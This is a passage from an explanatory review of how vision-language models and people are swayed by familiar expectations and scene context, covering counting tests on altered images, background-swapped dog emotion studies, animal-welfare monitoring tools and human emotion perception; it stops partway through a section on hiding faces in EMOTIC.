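The conference version of *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives each model's answers to two of the pictures. All five models counted four legs on the five-legged puma, and only one counted all four stripes on the altered Adidas shoe.

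The altered pictures are clear to people. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 participants for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Those who had 2 seconds counted the legs on altered animals correctly 93.75 per cent of the time, and even those who had 0.2 seconds were right half the time.

The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100 per cent on the original pictures and 25.11 per cent on the altered ones. The correct answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 and 0 per cent. The drop may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to answer "yes". *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left yes-or-no questions out of a similar test for this reason. The counting questions do not have this problem, and accuracy on them also fell for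 the altered pictures.

### Scores of newer models

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.72 per cent. Much of its improvement came from the chess pieces, where it scored 84.72 per cent. It scored 4.76 per cent on animal legs.

CounterCount, by Alzahrani and colleagues, tested 16 models from the middle of 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8. It used 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture shows a subject with its usual number of some part and the other shows it with a different number, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the models' mean accuracy was 91.6 per cent for normal pictures and 49.5 per cent for edited ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. In about 77 per cent of the models' errors on edited pictures, they chose the usual number.

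Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on edited ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters (64.6 per cent) and Qwen3.8 with 27 billion (62.1 per cent), did better on the edited pictures. A high score on normal pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model counts what is in the image.

These scores are higher than those on VLMBias, but the two tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress. Many of the edits in CounterCount are larger than a single extra leg, and the researchers switched reasoning off for the main results. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points on average. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

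Models missed removals more often than additions, giving the familiar count for 64 to 67 per cent of pictures with a part removed and 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. The difference is relevant to judgments of health, where a missing part can be a sign of a problem, and to images from which a lesion, the sign of disease, has been erased.

### Removing the background

Vo and colleagues suspected that the background made the subject easy to recognise and so prompted the familiar answer. To test this, they removed the background and asked the same counting questions. For the animals and logos, they used a segmentation program to cut out the target object. For the other tasks, they used code to remove the background or make it look very different.

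| Model | Correct, with background | Correct, without | Familiar answer, with background | Familiar answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 40.73% | 76.79% | 39.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.59% | 42.54% | 76.63% | 39.74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88% | 39.65% | 76.62% | 32.74% |
| o3 | 18.50% | 35.25% | 74.81% | 34.64% |
| o4-mini | 20.25% | 32.54% | 73.66% | 28.47% |
| Mean | 17.05% | 38.14% | 75.70% | 35.12% |

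Without the background, mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points, and every model improved. The share of familiar answers fell by 40.58 points, almost twice as much. In net terms, about half of the lost familiar answers were replaced by correct ones and the rest by other wrong counts. The models relied less on prior knowledge but often still could not count the parts.

In a follow-up test of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, Vo and colleagues cropped pictures of four-legged and five-legged mammals to the lower half, which contains the legs. With the cropped pictures, the model answered "four" for five-legged animals 78.30 per cent of the time, down from 99.43 per cent. But its accuracy over both kinds of animal also fell, from 49.71 to 41.95 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

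### Surroundings or familiarity

In this experiment, "background" includes more than scenery, so the 21.09-point gain can't be attributed to scenery alone. When a logo appears on a shoe or a car, the logo is the subject and the rest is scene context, but the blue field behind the stars of the European flag is part of the flag. In the follow-up, cropping a mammal to its legs removed most of the features that identify the species. Such removals hide the surroundings and also make the subject less familiar. Because the main result is an average over seven tasks, it doesn't show how large the gain would be if only the landscape behind a complete puma were removed.

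Several other results suggest that familiarity accounts for most of the failures with animals and everyday objects. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and heavily blurred everything else, including the scene and the rest of the subject. Accuracy on edited pictures rose by only 4.3 points, so hiding the scene alone would probably not have helped much more. The subjects were still recognisable, though, since a leg or a feather can be enough to identify a bird.

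Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, targeted the subject's identity more directly. They used tools that assign an approximate word to each visual token, and blocked the tokens that matched the familiar subject, such as "peacock" in a picture of a three-legged peacock. This raised the counting accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model by 14.2 points on a mixture of normal and altered animals. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 40.9 to 58.8 per cent. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens helped less, so giving the models less to process does not fully explain the improvement.

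Words can also strengthen the expectation. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, mean accuracy fell by 4.49 points. But the models do not need the name to form the expectation. Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no change when they replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, presumably because the models recognised the parrot anyway.

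The patterned grids are the best evidence in VLMBias that surroundings affect a model's answers. Each cell contains a number of dots or tally marks that depends on its distance from the edge, and one cell breaks the pattern. The researchers invented these grids, so no model could have memorised the count for a particular cell. Even so, 43.45 per cent of the answers gave the number that fit the surrounding pattern. Some of these answers may instead come from a model looking at the wrong cell, since cells at the same distance from the edge contain the same number of marks.

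### Whether the extra leg registers inside the model

Vo and colleagues tested whether a model might answer "four" because its vision encoder misses the fifth leg. They used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to extract one piece of information from a model's internal numbers, on LLaVA-OneVision. A probe on the vision encoder's output distinguished five-legged from four-legged mammals with 95.26 per cent accuracy. Another, on the last layer (processing step) of the language model, reached 89.08 per cent. The complete model scored 49.71 per cent on the same pictures.

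The probes may have succeeded partly by learning to detect traces of editing, if only the five-legged animals went through the final editing step, as in the main test.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced information through the model layer by layer. They used 197 pairs of original and altered pictures from VLMBias, with the same question for both pictures in a pair. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered correctly for 138 of the originals and gave the same answer for the altered version of 131 of them. It gave the right count for only 6 of the 197 altered pictures.

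For every layer, the researchers trained a probe to read a count from one to nine at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. When the model wrongly gave the familiar count for an altered picture, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50 per cent in 49.8 per cent of cases. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the figure was 62.5 per cent. In later layers, the familiar count became dominant.

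Therefore, in about half of its failures, the small model represents the edit but still answers with the familiar count. In the other half, it may have missed the edit or represented it in a way the probes could not read.

A count that a probe can read does not necessarily influence the answer. To test for influence, Zhou and colleagues used margins. A margin is the score for the true count in the altered picture minus the score for the familiar count. For each pair of pictures they computed two changes:

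internal change = probe's margin for the altered picture − probe's margin for the original

output change = model's margin for the altered picture − model's margin for the original

If the internal change drives the answer, pairs with a larger internal change should also have a larger output change. In the small model, an increase of one standard deviation in the internal change was associated with an increase in the output change of only 0.123 in layers 12 to 23, but 0.876 in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a LLaVA model also showed a strong link only in their later layers.

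These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened. While the small model processed an original picture, they replaced its internal state at the last position of the prompt with the state from the altered picture, one layer at a time. Replacements in early layers had almost no effect on the output margin. The average effect jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, mostly in the attention step, where each position gathers information from other positions, and reached 0.301 by the final layer.

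Part of this pattern comes from the method. After a replacement in an early layer, later layers can still gather information from the original picture, which shows the usual number of legs. The model may therefore already be using the information in the early layer even if replacing it there has a weak effect.

The final figure, 0.301, is easier to interpret because replacing the state at the very end reproduces the model's output for the altered picture. It is therefore the average effect of the edit itself, measured in log-odds, and it multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by about 1.35. A clearly visible extra leg is much stronger evidence than that, so the model retains some of the evidence but gives it far too little weight.

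### Prompts, pointing and worked examples

Simple instructions help little. When Vo and colleagues told their models to answer only from what was visible, accuracy rose by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers added 2.70. Alzahrani and colleagues warned their models that some images were digitally altered, which added 4.3 points. They also increased open models' attention to the counted parts, but even with the best of 12 settings for each model, the average gain was 3.3 points.

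Models that mark each item before counting do much better on legs. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, has a counting function that returns the position of every item it finds. It counted the legs correctly for 74.36 per cent of the altered animals. Molmo-72B can also point at items, and scored 90.11 per cent on the animal questions for which it did so. It chose when to point, so those questions may have been easier. Asking the five general models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by only 0.67 points, so they seem to lack a skill that Moondream and Molmo learned in training.

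Worked examples in the prompt, known as in-context examples, can greatly improve accuracy on altered pictures without any training. Wang and colleagues gave models up to 32 pictures with correct answers, balanced as far as possible between normal and altered subjects. The five tasks covered animal legs, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. With 16 examples, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion version. Accuracy on normal pictures rose by 2.9 points for the first and fell by 1.6 points for the second. Smaller models gained less.

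The trade-off was less favourable for counting. The largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on normal ones, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 and lost 7.0. At these rates, the examples improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18 per cent of the animals have an unusual number of legs. Illness in dogs is much more common than extra legs, so the trade-off could be better for judgments of health, but Wang and colleagues did not test those.

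The examples also helped less when the altered animal had four or five legs than when it had fewer. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples can bring out an ability the model already has but do not reliably strengthen a weak one.

Vo and colleagues got mixed results when they gave models only two examples, one normal animal and one altered. GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.52 to 25.27 per cent, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.18 to 1.84 per cent, and its reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were right. When they added stronger labels and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.81 per cent. With the same changes, the share of o4-mini's answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97.25 to 13.04 per cent, but its accuracy reached only 8.30 per cent because most of its answers were now wrong in other ways.

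### Training on edited pairs

Zhou and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on matched pairs from VLMBias, and its accuracy on the examples they analysed rose from 11.6 to 65.2 per cent. The training pictures came from the same benchmark, so the model may partly have learned those particular pictures. The SpuriVerse fine-tuning produced a similarly large gain but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

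Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, avoided that drawback with a form of distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities. Their teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a hint about the answer. One AI model planned a small image edit that would change the correct answer to a question, an image editor made the edit, and another model checked the result. This produced 2,365 pairs for training and 594 for testing.

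The training objective has three parts:

loss = mismatch on the original + mismatch on the edited picture + λ × mismatch in the change between them

The change is the difference between a model's log-probabilities for each possible next token on the two pictures. The last term penalises a student whose answer shifts less than the teacher's when the evidence changes. An expectation that affects both pictures equally cancels out of this term, so copying it does not reduce the penalty. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiment.

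Sun and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model answered correctly for both pictures. By this measure, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters improved from 47.64 to 65.82 per cent after training on pairs made in the same way as the test pairs. Three larger models scored lower, but they did not have the advantage of this training: Qwen3.8 scored 57.58 per cent, Kimi-K3 50.00 and DeepSeek-V4.1 43.43. The trained model's average on seven ordinary benchmarks also rose, from 77.29 to 80.97 per cent.

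Much of the improvement did not depend on the edited pictures. Distillation with the same kind of hint but only the original pictures reached 60.61 per cent. Adding the edited pictures without the last term, which compares the two answers, lowered the score to 59.12 per cent, so the edited pictures helped only when training included that term.

The test also differs from VLMBias in that its edits evidently did not contradict a strong expectation, whereas a fifth leg on a puma does. Before training, the small Qwen model answered correctly on 79.46 per cent of the edited pictures, but only 61.95 per cent of the originals. The results show that a model can learn to respond more consistently to changes in an image, but the method still needs to be tested on pictures where the familiar answer is wrong.

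## Dogs pasted onto sofas, grass and clinics

Nobody can verify a dog's feelings from a photograph the way they can count a puma's legs, and the dog can't report them. Some researchers who test models on animal emotions treat the opinion of a person who looked at the picture as the correct answer. Others create a situation and infer the emotion from it, for instance by assuming that a dog that can't get at its food is frustrated. When the answer is a person's opinion, high accuracy means that the model agrees with that person, who may be wrong about the dog.

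### GPT-4o and photographs of pets

In *Generative AI Meets Animal Welfare*, Cetintav, Guven and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 750 photographs of cats, dogs, rabbits, birds and other animals, and asked whether each animal was happy, angry or sad. Its answers matched the labels 50.2 per cent of the time. It answered "happy" for 570 of the 750 animals, including 188 of the 250 labelled sad.

It did better on 1,517 photographs of dogs, agreeing with 76.6 per cent of the labels even though there were now four categories: angry, happy, relaxed and sad. The photographs came from Dog Emotion, a public collection of 4,000 web images that its creator had labelled by hand. Veterinary professionals had checked the ones in the test, and the prompt was more detailed than before, so the improvement may not be due to the species alone. The most common error was calling a relaxed dog sad, which happened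 111 times.

When explaining its answers for dogs it correctly called relaxed, the model often used the word "environment". It mentioned one happy puppy's posture and tongue, then wrote that the green grass "adds to the cheerful atmosphere". Cetintav and colleagues treat the grass as a helpful cue. But a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer, so finding out whether the grass mattered requires changing it.

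### The same dogs on new backgrounds

Martvel and colleagues did this with 1,000 randomly chosen pictures from the same collection, 250 for each label. They first tested 11 models on the unedited pictures. OpenAI's models did about as well as GPT-4o had in Cetintav and colleagues' study, while Google's Gemini models did significantly worse. The Gemini models and LLaVA labeled most of the dogs "relaxed" or "sad".

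For the scene swaps, the researchers used only GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They cut out each dog with a segmentation program and pasted it at a random position onto a photograph of grass, a sofa, rain or a clinic. They also tested the cut-out dogs with no background, and the original pictures with metal bars laid over them.

| Change to the picture | Effect on GPT-4o mini's answers |
|---|---|
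| Dog pasted onto grass or a sofa | Fewer "sad", more "happy" and "relaxed" |
| Dog pasted into a clinic | Many dogs wrongly called "sad", almost none "relaxed" |
| Bars over the original picture | Many dogs wrongly called "sad", almost none "relaxed" |
| Dog pasted into rain | The most confusion between "relaxed" and "sad" |
| Background removed | No significant difference in accuracy from the originals |

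The contrast between the grass and the clinic is the strongest evidence here. The same dogs appear in both, with the same kind of pasting marks, yet the model's answers moved in opposite directions. The contrast also doesn't depend on label quality, because it compares the model's answers with each other.

The number of changed answers that were wrong is harder to determine. The collection's creator saw each dog in its original surroundings and may have labelled some dogs sad because they were in a kennel. If the model calls such a dog happy on grass, it contradicts the label but may not have misread the dog. Nobody established that the dogs' visible states were clear enough to count such answers as context overrides. Some shift towards "sad" in a clinic is also reasonable, since many dogs dislike clinics. But a quarter of the dogs were labelled "relaxed", so a shift that nearly eliminates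 that answer is much harder to defend.

Martvel and colleagues conclude that such models do not primarily rely on the dog itself, but their results suggest a weaker conclusion. GPT-4o mini did about as well on dogs cut out from their backgrounds as on the full photographs, so it must have been able to get most of its correct answers from the dog. This is compatible with a large scene effect, because the dog and its surroundings seldom conflict in ordinary photographs.

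However, the model may have been responding to the breed, coat and build visible in the cut-outs rather than to the dog's emotion. Martvel and colleagues suspect that breed influences the answers. A bloodhound's drooping face, for example, could look sad in any mood. In the study by Cetintav and colleagues, GPT-4o described a dog labelled angry as happy, partly because it looked well groomed.

The researchers also used only one photograph for each new setting, so the "clinic" effect could partly come from the colours or lighting of that particular clinic. They did not match the dogs to the light or perspective of the new scenes, and many cut-outs were incomplete because the original photograph showed only part of the dog. They tested the swapped backgrounds only on GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024, and not on the other ten models. The results show that a scene can change a model's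 judgment of a dog, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

### Labrador faces without a scene

Martvel and colleagues also tested whether models could judge a dog's state from its face, using pictures with more objective labels. The pictures came from an earlier experiment in which Bremhorst and colleagues filmed 29 Labrador retrievers in a laboratory while the dogs either expected a food reward ("positive anticipation") or could not get it ("frustration"). Software had cropped the video frames to the dogs' faces, leaving very little background. The test used 1,000 of these frames, half from each condition, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

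No model scored above 0.6, and most gave the same answer for nearly every picture. GPT-4o, the most accurate model on the web photographs, classified only 12 of the 1,000 faces, and 114 when the prompt told it to answer even if unsure. The models that did answer were close to guessing, so declining was arguably the better response.

Changing the instructions made no significant difference. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

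| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| "You are a dog" | 0.48 |
| "You are a dog behavioural expert" | 0.49 |
| Three imagined experts who discuss the picture | 0.51 |
| The same experts, with the original Labrador study attached | 0.51 |

Even if the model classified all 1,000 pictures, chance alone would move a score by about three points in either direction, so none of these results differs clearly from guessing. The last row is the most informative because the attached study describes how the dogs' faces differed between the two conditions, and the model still could not apply that description to the pictures.

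The dogs' faces do contain enough information to classify the pictures. Boneh-Shitrit and colleagues had trained a vision model on the same dataset, and it reached 89 per cent. Another model, which they trained on hand-coded facial movements without the images, reached 71 per cent, according to Martvel, Zamansky and colleagues (2025), in *Dog facial landmarks detection and its applications for facial analysis*. Both models learned from labelled examples recorded in that laboratory, whereas the vision-language models had none, so this is not a fair comparison between types of model.

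Bremhorst and colleagues coded parted lips and a dropped jaw more often in frustrated dogs than in dogs expecting food. People often take an open mouth for a smile, and GPT-4o apparently does too. Its explanations for happy dogs often included the words "mouth" and "tongue", and it described the well-groomed dog's open mouth as a possible smile. A general model that learned this association from captions would tend to misjudge a frustrated Labrador.

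The drop in accuracy from the web photographs to the Labradors cannot be attributed to the missing background, because the visible part of the dog and the labels also changed. The web pictures often show the whole dog, while the Labrador pictures show only the face. The four web labels are one person's opinions, while the two Labrador labels come from the experimental conditions. Both conditions involve an alert dog and a food reward, so they are probably harder to tell apart than an angry dog and a relaxed one. Showing the models the full frames from the Labrador videos would separate the effect of cropping from the effect of the labels.

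Martvel and colleagues did not test people on the Labrador faces, so it is unclear whether most people have the ability that the models lack.

### How people judge a dog in edited videos

People may well find the task difficult. In *Barking up the wrong tree* (2025), Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University tested human viewers with a scene swap in video. Molinaro filmed her father with Oliver, the family's 14-year-old pointer-beagle mix. According to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, her father showed Oliver something he liked, such as his leash or a toy, in the positive situations. In the negative ones, he gently scolded Oliver or presented a vacuum cleaner or a cat.

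In one experiment, students watched the original clips and versions in which Oliver appeared alone on a black background. They rated his emotions as more positive in the positive situations when they could see the full scene, but as equally positive in both kinds of situation when they saw only him.

In the other experiment, Molinaro combined her father's actions in one situation with Oliver's reaction to another. Viewers might see her father hold up a leash, followed by Oliver's response to the vacuum cleaner. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* reports that the researchers tested six combinations, some matched and some mismatched. On average, the ratings followed the situation. In ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?*, Molinaro says viewers described the dog as "bad and agitated" when he seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, but as happy and calm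 when the same behaviour seemed to be a reaction to his leash.

Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong* reports 400 participants in the first experiment and 513 in the second. BBC Science Focus' *Think you understand your dog?* reports 383 and 485, perhaps because the researchers excluded some participants from the analysis. Either way, many people took part, but they all watched the same dog. Zsófia Virányi, who studies dog cognition at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna, told Science News that the results show how people read this dog in these situations, not how they read dogs in general. She added that floppy-eared dogs like Oliver are much harder to read than dogs with pointed, mobile ears.

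Her objection also affects how to interpret the mismatched videos. If viewers could not tell Oliver's reactions apart on a black background, his body gave them almost no usable evidence, and it was sensible to rely on the situation, as it is when a dog is asleep with its back to the camera. To show that people override a clear sign, the experiment would need a dog whose reactions viewers can read without the scene. Wynne said that people would probably notice intense terror, which the researchers did not try to cause.

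Some evidence suggests that people can read a dog's face. *Humans Process Dog and Human Facial Affect in Similar Ways* describes a study by Bloom and Friedman, who photographed a police dog while its handler presented things meant to cause six different emotions. Viewers rated the pictures from the happy condition as mostly happy, and those from the negative conditions as more negative than happy. However, the study used only one dog, three dog experts had first picked out the most expressive pictures, and viewers rated the dog's neutral face as just as happy as its happy face.

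Molinaro and Wynne (2025), in *Paw-spective shift*, later used photographs to put students in a good, neutral or bad mood, then showed them clips of Oliver and two other dogs on black backgrounds. Photographs of people, objects and landscapes had no effect on how the students rated the dogs in the clips. After photographs of dogs, the good-mood group rated the dogs in the clips as slightly less happy than the bad-mood group did. The study did not change the scene around the dogs, so the result about scenes is still based on Oliver alone.

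### Whether models learned the habit from people

GPT-4o mini and the students both judged a dog more positively in pleasant surroundings and more negatively in unpleasant ones. An obvious explanation is that people judge dogs by their surroundings and write captions and labels accordingly, which models then learn from. Martvel and colleagues worry that training on such material could spread people's misreadings on a large scale.

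This is more plausible given what viewers in the study of Oliver said they had relied on. According to BBC Science Focus, they chose the situation least often, and most believed they were judging the dog's behaviour. If people who label pictures are equally unaware of the situation's influence, asking them to pay attention to the dog might not produce better labels. The same mismatch could appear in a model's explanations, which may mention posture and eyes even when the room determined the answer.

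But the similarity doesn't prove that models learned the association from inaccurate labels. Dogs are more often frightened in clinics than on sofas, so a model could learn it from accurate labels. It could also learn from text that clinics are unpleasant and apply this to any subject it sees in one. OpenAI and Google have not fully disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't trace the association to its source.

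To separate these explanations, researchers could have one group of people label full photographs of dogs and another group label the same dogs cut out of their backgrounds. They would then train two copies of a model on the full photographs, one with each set of labels, and compare how much swapping the scene changes each copy's answers. A smaller change in the copy trained on the cut-out labels would suggest that the labellers' habit is the main cause, while equal changes would mean that it is not.

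The association also occurs in models that only process images. *Dog facial landmarks detection and its applications for facial analysis* repeats a warning from Franzoni and colleagues that an image classifier may call a dog on a couch asleep because most dogs on couches in its training data were sleeping. When they compared ways of cropping videos of dogs, their classifier did best when shown only the face. Cropping out the scene removes a misleading cue, but the model must still be able to judge the dog's state from what remains. Their classifier was trained to do this, whereas the general models tested on Labrador faces were close to guessing.

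### Newer models and videos

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the background swaps with newer models. The closest follow-up is *K9-Bench* (Attarde, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which has 4,744 multiple-choice questions about 907 YouTube videos of dogs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions, using a guide to canine behaviour that the researchers had developed with a certified dog trainer.

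Attarde and colleagues first gave three language models the questions without the videos. At least two of the three chose the correct answer out of five options for 43 per cent of the questions. The wording may have revealed some answers, but general expectations about dogs probably helped too. The researchers removed these questions because a model could answer them without the video.

On the remaining questions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40.1 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o scored 30.8 per cent. The reasoning versions of the open Qwen3-VL models all scored slightly lower than the standard versions. All 11 models did better on questions about how a dog responds to its surroundings than on questions about its posture. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.0 per cent on the questions about surroundings and 37.7 per cent on those about posture. This gap is consistent with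 models interpreting scenes better than bodies, but the questions about surroundings also require watching the dog, and they may be easier.

Video should help in principle, because it shows how a dog moves and what happened just before. But it also shows the leash or the vacuum cleaner, the cues that misled people about Oliver. *Meow-Omni 1* (2026) introduces a model for cats that combines video with sound and biological signals. These biological signals might show distress in a cat that looks comfortable in its surroundings, if the model gives them enough weight.

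### Pet apps, clinics and farms

Owners are already using general AI models for this purpose. *AI can spot if your pet is in pain from one photo* (Komando, June 2026) told readers that the AI on their phones could read small signs of pain in a pet's face, and also covered when to skip the app and call a vet. Neither the background swaps nor the Labrador test measured pain, and "sad" is a poor substitute for it. But if pain judgments depend on the scene in the same way, a pet app would mostly err by reassuring the owners of dogs that need treatment, because owners take most of their photographs at home and a sofa shifts the answer towards "relaxed". Faunalytics similarly warns, based on the study of Oliver, that people may overlook pain or fear when nothing nearby seems to explain it.

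A clinic shifts the judgment the other way, toward "sad". If the room makes a model call nearly every dog sad, its answers can't help staff decide which patient needs attention first. Comparing dogs in the same room is safer than relying on a single answer. Suppose the clinic adds 3 to every dog's score for "sad", so that one dog's score rises from −2 to 1 and another's from 1 to 4. The model calls both dogs sad, but their scores still differ by 3. Staff can therefore rank the dogs correctly only if they see the scores.

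Specialised systems can be designed to exclude the background from the classification. A landmark model reduces an animal's face to a set of points, such as the corners of the eyes and the tips of the ears, and classifies only their positions. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* reports accuracies of about 77 per cent for this approach in detecting pain in cats, compared with about 65 per cent for ordinary image classifiers. The background can still interfere with finding the points, but it can't affect the classification directly. Even 77 per cent is too low for a tool to rule out pain without a vet. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Decoding of Animal Micro-Expressions* recommends treating a general model's answers as hypotheses if the model hasn't been trained for the task.

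On farms, a fixed camera films many animals against the same background. A constant shift matters little when comparing two cows in one barn, but it could distort a comparison between a barn and a pasture, or make an alarm go off too often or too rarely. In *AI for One Welfare*, Foris, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a task that should be easier than judging emotion, which was to say whether a cow's hind leg, hindquarter or udder was clean or dirty. They first showed it two clean and two dirty examples of each body part. The model then judged only eight pictures per body part, half of them clean, ten times each.

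The model was biased towards "dirty". The backgrounds often contained dirt, but removing them helped little. Showing only the relevant body part worked best, and these were the results:

| Body part shown alone | Accuracy | Dirty cases flagged | Clean cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hind leg | 71% | 100% | About 42% |
| Hindquarter | 62% | 100% | About 24% |
| Udder | 52% | 75% | About 29% |

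The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the test had equal numbers of clean and dirty pictures. The model called most clean body parts dirty even when the rest of the picture was hidden, so the scene was not the main problem. Foris and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble finding the right part of the cow and may have mistaken brown coats for dirt. In a barn, such low specificity would produce so many false alarms that farmers might stop responding to them.

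Companies already sell automated welfare monitoring systems that nobody outside the company has validated, according to Foris and colleagues. They also warn that farmers who rely on these systems may spend less time watching their animals, which would make them less likely to notice errors.

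## Human feelings read from the scene

Unlike a dog, a person can say how they feel, but the large photograph collections that researchers use to test models seldom include people's own reports of their feelings. Instead, strangers label the feelings by looking at the pictures. They use the surroundings too, often with good reason.

### Why observers need the situation

A face alone can be hard to read even when the feeling is intense. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (Saim, Duong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which observers often could not tell positive from negative feelings from the face, but could from the body.

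In the 1910s, the Russian film-maker Lev Kuleshov reportedly paired the same shot of an actor's neutral face with shots of a bowl of soup, a dead woman and a girl at play, and audiences reportedly saw hunger, grief and joy in the face. This influence of the surrounding shots became known as the Kuleshov effect. *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization* (Szaszkó and Loebus, 2026) reports that the original film is lost and that attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results.

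Calbi, Heimann and colleagues (2017), in *How Context Influences Our Perception of Emotional Faces*, showed 28 people short films of a neutral face looking off-screen, then a scene, then the same face again. Happy scenes included puppies and babies, and fearful ones included snakes and war. These are the shares of answers naming each emotion:

| Scene between the two shots of the face | Happiness | Fear | Sadness |
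|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 35.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Fearful | 4.8% | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| Neutral | 20.2% | 11.3% | 25.0% |

Participants could choose "other" but not "neutral", which probably pushed them towards naming an emotion. That can't explain the differences between rows, because the options were always the same.

Szaszkó and Loebus did offer "neutral" as an answer, and found a much weaker effect in 32 students. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), the students rated a neutral face 3.98 on average after a pleasant picture and 3.87 after an unpleasant one. The pictures had no detectable effect on which emotion the students named. The faces looked straight into the camera, and the students rated each picture before they saw the face, so nothing suggested that the person was reacting to the picture. Szaszkó and Loebus think the stronger effect may depend on the impression that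 the person is reacting to the scene. An ordinary photograph usually gives that impression because it shows the person in the scene.

Relying on the scene is reasonable when the face is neutral, so a strong expression is a harder test of the scene's influence. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, Aviezer and colleagues placed faces showing disgust on bodies in different contexts. Participants called the expression anger on 80 per cent of trials when the context was angry. In another experiment, 80 per cent of the disgusted faces seemed negative when the man was holding soiled underwear, but none did when the body was that of a bodybuilder showing off his muscles.

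Most of these changes were to the body, which is part of the subject, although the underwear counts as scene context. *Asymmetries of Influence* adds that the effect was largest for anger, whose facial expression resembles disgust, and smallest for fear. *Emotional signals from faces, bodies and scenes influence observers' face expressions* describes an experiment closer to a scene swap. Participants saw a body in a scene for a tenth of a second and were told to ignore the scene, but they still recognised angry bodies better in angry scenes than in happy ones.

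Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) used less contrived combinations of face and context in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*. They used 604 photographs of actors reacting to written scenarios, and compared emotion judgments based on the face, the scenario and both together. Judgments from the scenario alone predicted the combined judgments as well as a formula that used both sources, and sometimes better. Judgments from the face alone were not enough to predict them. People relied more on the face for emotions whose expressions they often see in daily life, such as happiness.

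The case for using context is therefore strong, because a system that ignored the situation would miss much of what people use to understand one another. But if people rely on the situation this heavily, their labels for feelings will partly describe the situation.

### What EMOTIC's labels measure

EMOTIC is a widely used collection of 23,571 everyday photographs containing 34,320 labelled people. Annotators judged how the person in a marked box feels, choosing from 26 categories such as happiness, fear and engagement. *Contextual Emotion Recognition using Large Vision Language Models* (Etesam, Yalçın and colleagues, 2024) reports that the face is not visible for about a quarter of these people. In those cases, annotators could use only the body and the surroundings.

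The labels record *apparent emotion*, which is what annotators perceived when they saw the person and the scene, not what the person felt. Only one annotator labelled each person in the training set, compared with five in the validation set and three in the test set, so a model can learn one annotator's misreading as the correct answer.

An invented example shows how such labels can favour a model that follows the scene. Suppose a test has 100 pictures of guests at birthday parties, 10 of whom look clearly sad, but the annotators label six of those ten "happy" because of the party. A model that answers "happy" for every picture agrees with 96 labels, while a model that reads every guest correctly agrees with only 94. This ranking is fair if the aim is to predict what an onlooker would think, but it puts the worse model first if the aim is to find a guest who needs help.

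Etesam and colleagues also tested how well a system could identify a person's emotions without seeing the person. One program wrote a caption for the picture, and GPT-4 chose emotion labels from the caption alone. It scored 22.3 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. Choosing labels at random, weighted by how common each emotion was, scored 19.5, and always naming the six most common emotions scored 15.0. GPT-4's margin over random labels was small, and some of it may not have come from the scene, because the caption could mention what the person was doing.

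### Hiding the face

If models mostly followed the scene, covering people's faces should make little difference. Saim and colleagues covered the faces in EMOTIC and in HECO, another collection of images of people in everyday settings. They reduced the labels to six basic emotions and "neutral". They asked for the emotion with a plain prompt, then with a more detailed one in which they also asked for a description of the body and a short narrative. The table gives F1 scores.

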